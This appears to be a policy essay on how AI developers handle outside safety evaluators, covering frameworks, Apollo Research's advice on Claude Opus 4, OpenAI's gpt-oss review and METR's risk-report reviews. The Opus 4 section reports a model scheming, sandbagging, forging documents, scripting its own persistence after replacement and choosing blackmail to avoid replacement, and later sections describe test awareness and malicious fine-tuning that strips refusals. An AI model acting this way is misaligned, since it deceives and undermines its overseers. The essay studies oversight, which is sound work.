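xAI has weakened its promises. In February 2025 it committed itself to letting external red teams, meaning people who attack a system to find its flaws, test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Reading an unredacted document is a poor substitute for testing the safeguards. Even xAI's firmer promises have proved unreliable: Stelling and colleagues note that it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework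 committed it to sharing evaluation results.

### What the qualifiers allow

One can test each of these promises by asking what evidence would show that the company had broken it. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public risk report, so an employee could prove a breach by showing that a paragraph had been removed without notice. A promise to use external evaluations "as appropriate" fails this test, because a company that consulted nobody could say that no external evaluation was appropriate, and no document could prove otherwise.

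Some qualifiers give the company discretion in less obvious ways. Anthropic says it will usually consult "trusted" outsiders, but it chooses whom to trust and could stop trusting an evaluator after a harsh report. Google DeepMind's framework says the company "may" update its safety arguments and protections "if deemed necessary", which leaves open whether it would make a change even after deciding one was necessary.

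Companies have reasons to keep some discretion. A new kind of danger may have no competent outside evaluator yet, and a rigid rule could force a company to hire an incompetent one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that flexibility may be practical while methods are changing, and that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability.

A company can keep the final decision on a release and still report what its evaluators advised. It could promise to name in every system card the evaluators it consulted and state whether any of them advised against the release, or explain why it consulted none. This would add a few paragraphs per model, and outsiders could check most of it by asking the evaluators.

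### How the frameworks scored on outside input and internal challenge

Stelling and colleagues graded the companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and then did so. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each criterion, a researcher scored every company from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) and recorded the supporting quotations. Two more researchers checked the scores for consistency. Companies got less credit for writing "we may" than "we will".

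The scores are low. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%.

No company scored above 25% for letting third parties vet or contribute to its test protocols. Anthropic (50%) and OpenAI (25%) scored highest for letting outsiders repeat their tests of dangerous capabilities, but both kept the right to decide whether to allow it. All twelve companies scored zero for committing to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

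Internal challenge means having someone in the company whose job is to push back on management. OpenAI scored 50% on this for the role of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 scored the same for their own arrangements. Anthropic and Meta scored 25%, and the other seven companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI scored 90% for having a standing advisory committee, while Anthropic scored 10% because it asks for comments but has no such committee. For board oversight, OpenAI scored 90% and Anthropic scored 25%. Anthropic scored 75% for having the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as an additional overseer.

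These percentages look more precise than they are. A score of 25% means a topic was "partially" addressed and 50% means "moderately", and reasonable graders could disagree about which applies. The researchers also graded only the frameworks, so a company with good practices but a terse document would score poorly. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's scores.

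Anthropic's scores are also out of date, because they apply to version 2.2. In explaining the 75% for the LTBT, Stelling and colleagues quote the passage that promised it "any external feedback" before deployment. Anthropic has since removed that promise and given the LTBT its powers over external review, so a new score could be higher or lower.

The study's finding that none of the twelve documents contained a promise on independent reporting also needs updating. It was probably the study's most reliable finding, since the absence of such a promise was easy to see. Anthropic now promises formal reviewers of its risk reports that it will not restrict what they publish, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct, except to protect confidential information.

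Anthropic's entries in the table describe its July 2026 policy, and the other entries describe frameworks from 2025. "None known" means that Stelling and colleagues report no such arrangement.

| Developer | Who receives the objection? | Who decides? | Must the company answer in writing? | Does the board see it? | Must the company publish an overruling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and RSO, if it concerns a risk report | The chief executive and RSO; the board and LTBT must also approve if comparison with competitors' risk plays a major role | No | Not necessarily; it receives the report and internal feedback after approval | No, but it must publish why it accepts the risk |
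| OpenAI | The SAG, if staff consider it relevant | The leadership; the board can reverse the decision | None known | Its safety committee can ask for it | None known; promises its reasoning for major deployments |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The same unnamed function | None known | None known | None known |
| Meta | None known | A leadership team | None known | None known | None known |
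| xAI | None known | Unclear | None known | None known | None known |
| Microsoft | None known | Designated senior executives | None known | None known | None known; promises evaluation results and a risk classification |
| Amazon | Senior managers, if a result exceeds a danger threshold | Apparently senior leadership | None known | None known | None known |

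## An evaluator's advice against release: Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it disclosed that Apollo had advised against deploying an early version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) quotes Apollo's advice and then gives the company's answer. Four weeks later Apollo published its own account, with new tests of the released model. Outsiders rarely get this much detail about a dispute between a developer and an evaluator, but it is still hard to say whether Anthropic followed the advice.

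### What Apollo tested and what it advised

Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 to test for sabotage, wanting it to catch anything Anthropic's own assessment had missed. Apollo was to test whether the model could undermine the people in charge of it and whether it was inclined to. It relied largely on tests for "in-context scheming". In a typical test, the model works for an invented company, has a goal, and learns along the way that the company is about to act against that goal, perhaps by replacing the model. The evaluators then check whether the model resorts to deception.

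The results depend heavily on how hard Apollo pushes the goal. With a "strong goal nudge", Apollo might tell the model to advance renewable energy and add, "Nothing else matters." With no nudge, Apollo just states the goal. In one test for deliberate underperformance, Apollo can leave the goal out, so any scheming must come from what the model learned in training.

Apollo reported that the snapshot deceived people strategically more than any other leading model it had studied. The snapshot sometimes kept up the deception when questioned, and could deliberately do badly on a test when it learned that a high score would get it withdrawn. In the most extreme run Apollo described, the snapshot forged a "legally binding" company commitment to animal welfare, with invented signatures and $5 billion in penalties, and wrote scripts to keep restoring its preferred settings after it was replaced. The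 plan would probably have failed even in the toy setting, partly because the snapshot had misconfigured one of the scripts.

Apollo objected to how often the snapshot schemed, though it thought the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe when it did. It wrote that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally." "Internally" meant use by Anthropic's own staff, so keeping the snapshot from customers would not have been enough to follow the advice. The advice that Anthropic published includes no rates of scheming and no condition under which Apollo would change its mind.

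### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic accepted most of the findings. Its staff had seen similar behaviour in the snapshot, and it called the increase from Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous model, "highly concerning". But it doubted how much the tests revealed about ordinary use. Most of Apollo's prompts urged the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", none asked it to act as a typical helpful assistant, and some of the invented companies had names like "SocialMedia Co."

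Anthropic attributed the results largely, but not entirely, to the snapshot's known tendency to obey harmful system prompts. System prompts are the standing instructions a business gives a model before any customer uses it. When Anthropic told an early snapshot to act as a black-market shopping assistant, it tried to find weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, the company discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Fortune reported that restoring the dataset had largely solved the problem. By its own account, however, Anthropic did not think the omission was the only cause and had to change its training in several other ways.

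Anthropic did not have results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied mainly on its own automated audit, in which an AI agent poses as a user and follows one of 207 instructions written by staff. Some of the instructions tell the agent to set traps much like Apollo's. Another model then grades the conversations, which numbered 414 for the final Opus 4. Based on these and other tests, Anthropic believed that the model's behaviour in scenarios like Apollo's was "now roughly in line with other deployed models."

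This evidence supports the claim that Anthropic had fixed the obedience problem. When a system prompt asked the model to help sell sham medical products, early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final version complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. The evidence on scheming is weaker. Anthropic had used a few prompts from the automated audit to train the bad behaviour away, so the audit was no longer a fully independent check, though the company added new instructions to the audit and expected the overlap to have little effect. It also reported that the final model took extreme actions to preserve itself more often than earlier models did, though such actions were still rare and hard to provoke. In a scenario where its only options were blackmail or accepting replacement, it chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the replacement shared its values.

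Anthropic released the model because it had found no coherent hidden goals, a general preference for safe behaviour, and little ability to act effectively on any bad impulse. It concluded that its concerns did not amount to "a major new risk". Apollo had also ruled out catastrophe, at least for the snapshot. Any remaining disagreement was about whether frequent deception is enough reason to withhold a model that is too weak to do great harm by it.

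### Apollo's tests of the released model

Apollo eventually tested the released version. Apollo's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) compares it with the early snapshot on seven tasks. Anthropic allowed Apollo to include the snapshot's results.

Without a nudge, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, a statistically significant difference. It still schemed more than any of the Claude Sonnet models. Apollo found no significant overall change with a strong nudge, as the model improved on four tasks and got worse on three.

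These results don't fit well with Anthropic's diagnosis. If the snapshot schemed mainly because it was too obedient, and Anthropic fixed that, the biggest improvement should have come where Apollo pushed the model hardest, but Apollo found the opposite. The diagnosis could still be right, because Anthropic trained the model to resist openly harmful instructions, and "advance renewable energy" isn't one. But Anthropic could have learned of the discrepancy before launch by asking Apollo to rerun the tests.

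Apollo was unsure whether its advice had been right or overcautious, because it didn't know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or what safeguards the finished model would have. It had formed its view before testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that Opus 4 may have been less unusual than it first looked. Apollo now described the advice as a "soft recommendation" against deploying the snapshot "before further investigation and safety training", and complained that people had misunderstood it.

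The misunderstanding is unsurprising, because the published sentence didn't mention investigation or training. Apollo offered a better version, in which it warned that everyday users would probably encounter some form of deception and recommended finding the cause and doing more safety training before deployment. Anthropic could have checked its work against that version. Apollo promised to make more specific recommendations in future.

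### Whether Anthropic followed the advice

On a literal reading, Anthropic met Apollo's recommendation, which concerned a snapshot that was never released to the public. Anthropic investigated the fault and retrained the model, as Apollo later said it had wanted. Apollo's tests then found a real improvement when the model was not nudged, the setting that worried Apollo most in its reworded advice.

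But by launch day nobody had repeated Apollo's tests, so Anthropic was relying on its own judgement that its fix had worked. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive such advice and then not hire it again for the final version. The same reader thought the system card was good overall and considered companies that disclose nothing far worse. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism.

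The criticism is sound. In computer security, an auditor who finds a serious fault tests again after the repair, because repairs can fail or create new faults. Retesting was especially important here because the obedience of the model Apollo examined may have hidden subtler faults, which Apollo could look for only after Anthropic had dealt with the obedience.

Both organisations thought the model too weak to cause a disaster by scheming, and releasing it let many more people examine it. These are decent reasons not to delay the launch by months. But unless Apollo was unavailable, they don't explain why Anthropic could not have arranged a quick rerun of an existing set of tests.

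Anthropic acted on Apollo's warning but released the model without outside confirmation that its response had worked. It got partial confirmation a few weeks later, in June. If those results had been worse, millions of people would already have had access to the model.

Apollo also advised against internal use. Employees tried the model for ordinary work before launch, but Anthropic has not said whether they used the snapshot that Apollo tested, or one with the same fault. The company has since given such decisions more attention. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how it reviews models before its staff use them.

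### Testing one snapshot and releasing another

A developer usually keeps training a model until shortly before release, while an evaluator needs time to test it. Early testing gives the developer time to fix the problems an evaluator finds, but the fixes make the findings out of date. Findings from later testing apply to the released model but are harder to act on because the launch date is close. Apollo's advice came early, so it was useful to Anthropic but gave the public little information about the model they could use.

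An evaluator can test an early version of a model and then check whether its findings hold for the final one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute spent three working days on an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions also appeared to apply to the final model. OpenAI has given Apollo Research versions closer to the finished product. In *Scheming research*, a list of its published assessments, Apollo describes the version of GPT-5.4 it tested as "near-final" and the version of GPT-5.5 as a "representative final checkpoint".

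Both methods still require judgement, because a near-final snapshot can change and an evaluator may have little basis for calling an earlier one representative. But either would have narrowed the gap in the Opus 4 case, where Anthropic reported that the model's behaviour had changed a great deal between the version Apollo tested and the one released to customers.

### Gaps in the public record

Anthropic and Apollo have both been more open than most organisations in their position. Their accounts still leave these questions unanswered:

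- When did Apollo send its advice? The transcript it published from the early snapshot carries dates from late April 2025, but Apollo made up dates to keep its scenarios believable, so they are only a hint.
- Who at Anthropic read the advice, and who decided that the retrained model had answered it?
- Did the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) see the advice before the release?
- Did Anthropic ask Apollo to test the final version, and did Apollo have time?
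- Did Apollo say in private what would have satisfied it?

Anthropic says that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer chose the level of safeguards for the model, and that the board and the LTBT received a report on its capabilities. But the tests required for that decision covered weapons, hacking and autonomy, so the report may not have included a warning about deception. The policy at the time required the two executives to pass on any external feedback before going ahead, which should have included Apollo's advice. Nobody has published evidence of whether they passed it on.

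### Claude Opus 4.6 and a withheld verdict

Apollo continued to work with Anthropic after giving this advice. It tested a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the model's release in September 2025 and found that it sometimes underperformed on purpose and was strongly aware of being tested.

Apollo then received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests it found no "egregious misalignment", but the model's outputs often mentioned that it was in a test. A model that detects a test may behave well only for that reason. Apollo doubted that it could learn much without substantial new experiments, which would have taken a long time, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic published a statement that Apollo had co-written, including the warning that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

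Apollo declined because the model recognised the tests and Apollo had no time to build better ones. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so Apollo had at most twelve days before launch. The lack of time was probably important, because in May Apollo published findings on Meta's model Muse Spark even though that model had the highest rate of test awareness Apollo had ever seen. In his commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises the worry that Anthropic is interested only in outside tests that fit into about three days.

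The AI Security Institute faced a similar problem but chose to publish its result with a warning. It reported that it had found no attempts to sabotage safety research, and added that the model could tell which of two conversations was a test 80% of the time. In the institute's tests, though, the model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. An evaluator can reasonably publish a weak result with a warning or withhold it, but withholding it prevents people from quoting the reassuring finding without the warning.

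A developer needs to respond differently when an evaluator withholds a verdict than when it gives a negative one. Apollo's advice against deploying the Opus 4 snapshot was based on a claim about the model, so Anthropic could try to address it by changing the model. When Apollo withheld a verdict on Opus 4.6, its claim was about its own tests. Retraining would not have addressed that, and might have made things worse if the model had merely learned to stop mentioning that it was being tested. The useful response would have been to give Apollo more time, or help it build tests that the model could not recognise.

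Anthropic did not overrule Apollo by releasing Opus 4.6, because Apollo had given no advice on the release. But Anthropic also could not count Apollo's work in the model's favour, so it had to justify the release with other evidence. It is true that "Apollo found no egregious misalignment", but a careless reader would take this to mean that the model had passed. A less scrupulous developer could also avoid negative advice by giving evaluators too little time to reach a conclusion.

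The LessWrong essay *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* complains that Anthropic buried Apollo's decision as "a procedural footnote". That is a little harsh, since the system card gives the decision its own heading and describes it bluntly. The essay is more convincing about the consequences, because Anthropic's stated response, that it remained interested in outside testing with Apollo and others, committed it to nothing.

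As of August 2026, Apollo listed no assessment of a later Anthropic model, though it had since published findings on three more OpenAI models and Muse Spark. Neither company seems to have explained this, and there may be an innocent reason, such as unpublished work by Apollo. Anthropic still uses outside evaluators. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic cited METR's tests as consistent with its view of how far the model could automate AI research, and it did so again for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Those tests address a different question from Apollo's, because a model can be deceptive even if it is poor at research.

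Test awareness has become a problem for Anthropic's own audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and let that influence what it did, in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic relied on an earlier form of this kind of audit in 2025, when it concluded that it had fixed what Apollo found in Opus 4.

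## Recommendations answered one by one: the outside review of gpt-oss

A few weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI received outside advice that was much easier to check than Apollo's. Before releasing its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its safety tests, and they made 22 recommendations. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's equivalent of a system card, lists the recommendations the company adopted and gives reasons for declining three others. METR, one of the reviewers, published its own tally in October, which differs slightly from OpenAI's account.

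### Why OpenAI wanted a review before release

OpenAI normally runs its models on its own computers. If someone finds a dangerous use for one, the company can add a filter, ban the user or withdraw the model. With gpt-oss, it published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who downloads them can keep and retrain them. OpenAI acknowledges that it could not add protections or revoke access after the release. Objections therefore had to come before the release to be useful. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still had reservations in July and wanted more safety tests.

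The usual test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests is a poor measure of the risk from open weights, because an attacker can train the refusals away. OpenAI therefore simulated such an attack. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. They call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

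They wanted to know whether such an attacker could raise gpt-oss to "High" capability under OpenAI's safety framework. A model counts as High in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

Since few outsiders could repeat these experiments, OpenAI asked for a methodology review from METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had an hour to question the authors. The draft described a trial run on o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. The timing was sensible because OpenAI could still change the main experiment, but it meant that the reviewers gave their advice before anyone had results for the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

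### What the reviewers could recommend

METR's account of the review describes the rules OpenAI set for which recommendations were in scope. A recommendation had to bear on catastrophic risk and either draw out more of the model's dangerous capabilities or add a test. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain.

The time limit kept the advice practical, but it ruled out slow tests, which may be the most informative. A commenter with laboratory experience, replying to Ryan Greenblatt's post *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, points out that written tests miss physical skills, such as handling a pipette without contaminating the sample. To measure whether a model helps with those skills, researchers would have to put novices in a laboratory with it, and they could hardly design and finish such a study in under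 three weeks.

OpenAI also narrowed the review's scope. An earlier version of its guidelines invited suggestions about protections, but the final one did not. OpenAI also did not ask METR about actors with more resources than its imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and publishes the result for others to build on. This seems a realistic route to misuse, because OpenAI hoped companies would customise the model.

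METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights. The reviewers could tell OpenAI that a test was too weak, but the review gave them no way to recommend keeping the model private.

### How many recommendations OpenAI adopted

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as high-urgency. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as incorporated. METR's own figures, with totals added, come to eight:

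| Category | High-urgency: implemented / recommended | All: implemented / recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out capabilities | 4 / 4 | 5 / 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 / 1 | 2 / 6 |
| Protections | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Other information | 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
| **Total** | **5 / 6** | **8 / 17** |

One recommendation probably accounts for the difference. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and it judged that OpenAI had "partially addressed" this. The table has no column for partial answers, so the item appears as not implemented. OpenAI lists it as implemented, and counting it that way changes the totals to nine of 17 and six of six.

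METR was more lenient about another recommendation. It had asked for plots, for both biology and hacking, of how performance grows when the model gets more computing time per question. It counts this recommendation as implemented, although it credits OpenAI with providing the plots for only one evaluation. Wallace and colleagues also published plots of this kind for hacking. Because METR's strictness varies this much, the difference between eight and nine matters less than which recommendation is in dispute.

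Outside the urgent group, OpenAI implemented only three of METR's 11 recommendations. Putting the urgent ones first was reasonable with a launch approaching. But METR published the text of only the six urgent items, so outsiders can't judge the importance of the others that OpenAI didn't implement.

OpenAI's public figures are harder to use because they combine the recommendations of all three reviewers. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. METR cites the model card for the figure of nine out of 17, but the card has no separate count for METR, so OpenAI may have supplied that number privately.

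The pooled figures also don't fit METR's by simple subtraction. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the pooled 22 leaves five for SecureBio and Kang, but subtracting METR's six urgent ones from the pooled 12 leaves six. OpenAI presumably merged suggestions that overlapped, but it doesn't explain how. Its list of adopted recommendations has ten entries rather than 11, perhaps because one entry combines two. None of this suggests bad faith, but it means that nobody outside OpenAI can match its answers to the advice it received.

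At least some of the advice improved OpenAI's evidence. An early version of ProtocolQA, a test in which the model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI corrected the test and reran it on every model. It also trained the attacker's version of gpt-oss on procedures with deliberate errors, and built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, from procedures that aren't available online. Even with the extra training, gpt-oss scored below the expert baselines on both tests.

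### The dispute over what counts as "High"

METR's unresolved recommendation concerned the core of OpenAI's safety argument, which was that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally less capable than o3, another OpenAI model, and that o3 was itself below High. But o3 was close to High. METR notes that it had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. METR therefore wanted to know what results would make a model High, and why ProtocolQA was among the tests.

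Whether the models reached expert level depends on which baseline OpenAI uses. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. The baseline labels are also inconsistent, since the model card calls 54% on ProtocolQA the expert consensus, while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile. OpenAI lists clearer expert baselines among the recommendations it adopted.

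OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process" based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. It added that ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure. METR read the published paper, found no clear criteria and raised the matter again. OpenAI then replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

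Pre-registering a threshold means writing down the pass mark before seeing the score, so that nobody can move it afterwards. This reassures outsiders only if one of them has seen the mark or can later verify when the company set it. The two replies are compatible, since OpenAI's framework treats test scores as indicators and leaves the final decision to judgment. But because judgment can override the threshold, it constrains the decision less than the word "threshold" suggests.

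OpenAI could fairly argue that it shouldn't be bound by thresholds, because no test score captures the danger of a biological weapon and a rigid pass mark would mislead people. But that argument doesn't justify hiding the thresholds from METR, which had signed a nondisclosure agreement and had already seen unpublished details of the training data. METR reports no explanation from OpenAI.

As a compromise, METR suggested that developers regularly update their thresholds and share them with the public, or at least with reviewers, before running the tests. OpenAI had already published one indicative threshold, 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, but because the test was new, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI chose the threshold before or after seeing the first scores.

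The published exchange ends with METR hoping that OpenAI will open its thresholds to outside scrutiny in future. By then the weights had been public for weeks, so OpenAI had at least partly overruled METR on this point. OpenAI's web version of the model card corrects a misspelled name in the list of recommendations but still records this one as implemented. OpenAI's account does not mention the dispute.

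The High label matters more in practice for open models than for others. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and hacking, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards the company added in response. OpenAI has no comparable way to protect a model that people run on their own machines.

### The passage OpenAI asked METR to remove

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it did make one material edit. Its discussion of the criteria for High had originally mentioned differences between the early draft of the paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because OpenAI considers the contents of pre-release drafts confidential.

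That is reasonable as a general rule, because researchers write more freely in drafts they don't expect outsiders to quote, and drafts contain mistakes. But OpenAI claimed to have clarified its criteria in response to METR's advice, and the obvious way to check was to compare the text before and after. The edit removed that comparison from the one disputed item.

METR handled the edit well by telling readers in a footnote what kind of material it had removed, which recommendation the material concerned and what reason OpenAI gave. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and who has it. OpenAI has kept its right of approval since then. METR (2026) reports that it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

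### Three recommendations OpenAI declined

OpenAI declined 11 of the 22 recommendations but gave public reasons for declining only three, which reviewers had marked as urgent. It later wrote that it had "provided rationales for those we did not adopt". This is true of what it told the reviewers, since METR confirms that it received reasons, but OpenAI hasn't published its reasons for the other eight. It also doesn't say who made the three urgent recommendations. They probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR says that OpenAI at least partly addressed all of METR's urgent items.

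One recommendation was to use "best-of-N" (generating several attempts and selecting the best) on every test. OpenAI replied that it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain from rerunning everything. Outsiders can check much of this. Wallace and colleagues found that none of their extra methods added more than four percentage points on hacking challenges. On one biology test, taking the most popular of several answers didn't help. But neither result covers ProtocolQA, where a gain would have mattered most. Wallace and colleagues also list best-of-N among the methods that might have raised performance. Anyone with enough computing power can try best-of-N on the public gpt-oss, but not on the maliciously fine-tuned versions, which OpenAI kept private.

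A second recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI said that the test gave a unique safety signal, that removing it would leave a major gap, and that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope. Keeping an imperfect test and adding a better one seems the right scientific choice. But OpenAI also had an interest in keeping ProtocolQA, because it was the only one of the original four biology tests on which o3 had fallen short of the experts. An outsider can't tell how much difference removing it would have made without knowing how OpenAI weighs the tests, which METR was refused.

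In the third recommendation, a reviewer asked OpenAI to estimate how well an attacker could do with two models, using a stronger closed model for most questions and gpt-oss for those the closed model refused to answer. OpenAI replied that closed models hardly ever refuse the harmless stand-in questions that make up most of its tests, so the estimate would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

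The published refusal data broadly support this, but OpenAI concedes one exception, a set of questions on planning a biological attack that it developed with the firm Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI's released models score about zero on these questions because they refuse to answer, while the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the expert baseline. The comparison would have been informative here because an open model could give attackers answers that OpenAI's released models refuse to give. In OpenAI's favour, rival open models did about as well once researchers got past their refusals, so attackers already had other ways to get those answers.

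In all three cases, outsiders can check OpenAI's reasons to the extent that it published the data behind them. For the first and third, OpenAI refers to experiments, and the paper includes at least some of the results. Its reason for the second depends on criteria that only OpenAI has seen.

### What the reviewers thought of the conclusion

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after malicious fine-tuning. None of the published documents records whether the three reviewers agreed. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) states that three independent expert groups reviewed the company's method, that it adopted "many" of their recommendations (it adopted half), and that the findings informed the release. A casual reader could easily conclude from this announcement that the experts had endorsed the result.

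Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, noticed the gap soon after the release. He praised the review and thought OpenAI had chosen its experts fairly, but found it unclear what they thought of the overall interpretation. He guessed that they were mostly content with the quality of the tests. He was broadly content with it too, but did not accept that the tests ruled out High. He estimated a chance of about 25% that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High, and 35% for o3. He still tentatively supported the release, partly because open models help safety research.

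Greenblatt's percentages are guesses, but his position is coherent, and a reviewer could have held it too. If one did, a list of adopted recommendations would not show it, because such a list covers objections to the tests but not to what OpenAI concluded from them. OpenAI could also have asked each reviewer whether they agreed that the model was below the High threshold. METR would have struggled to answer because it didn't know where that threshold was.

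OpenAI also made the final judgment on a second claim, that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. SecureBio, which reviewed the method and also tested the model, found that the fine-tuned version generally outperformed DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model available to it for comparison. Two newer Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI itself compared them with gpt-oss and found them competitive. The claim is plausible, particularly as OpenAI had not fine-tuned the newer models and so probably underestimated them. But before OpenAI added its own comparison, the outside evidence suggested the opposite.

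### Whether anyone has repeated the format

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it hoped to extend this kind of review to other cases where it isn't practical for outsiders to run the tests. No developer, including OpenAI, appears to have since published a list of the recommendations it adopted and declined.

The nearest equivalents come from reviewers. In its first review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR then wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) to take account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The updated review no longer contains the objection, and an appendix explains the main differences between the two versions. Readers can see what the criticism was and that a correction would satisfy METR, which is more than OpenAI's list offers. The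 reviews don't give the developer's reasons for rejecting any advice it didn't take.

OpenAI has since moved towards giving evaluators closer access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces work with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce under protocols that include dispute resolution and publication. Such an arrangement could easily include a list of answered recommendations like the one for gpt-oss, which took up less than two pages.

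## Published reviews of a developer's own risk report

METR publishes its own objections when it reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, whereas most of what the public knows about the advice on gpt-oss comes from OpenAI, which received it. Anthropic argues in the report that the risk from its models is acceptable. METR reads a fuller version than the public gets, asks questions, and then lists the points on which it disagrees. It has done this five times since October 2025. In the first three reviews, it accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about the level of risk, though in one it found that Anthropic's evidence did not support that conclusion.

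### What Anthropic's policy requires

Section 3.6 of the Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how such reviews should work, although Anthropic calls the practice an experiment. A review is compulsory only when a risk report meets both of these conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible reason.
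- The public version is "significantly redacted", so that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can each decide that this is the case.

The LTBT can also request a review, public or private, when neither condition applies.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the LTBT must approve them. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including how the results can be misleading. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work cannot have relatives, partners or housemates there. Under the policy, reviewers should also have reasons to be candid. It gives the example of an unsuitable team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.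 This is a weak standard, since an evaluator that earned nine-tenths of its revenue from AI companies could arguably meet it.

Reviewers receive the report after Anthropic's executives have approved it and within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the LTBT consider the report, and may later require this. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and it says that sensitivity alone is not enough reason to withhold material.

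The review must assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and it must recommend ways to reduce the risk. Reviewers state under the heading "areas of disagreement" whether they dispute any key claim and why. The gpt-oss review had no such heading, so readers don't know what its three reviewers thought of OpenAI's conclusion.

Reviewers also apply four tests to the redactions:

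1. **Scope:** what kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. **Justification:** do the reviewers agree with the reasons it gave?
3. **Balance:** do the redactions weigh the company's interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency?
4. **Materiality:** does any redaction bear on one of the reviewers' own disagreements?

The fourth test is the most useful to outsiders because it shows whether they are missing the evidence behind a dispute. Reviewers can still criticise Anthropic's conduct, as long as they protect confidential details such as a model's size or cost.

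### The pilot review of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

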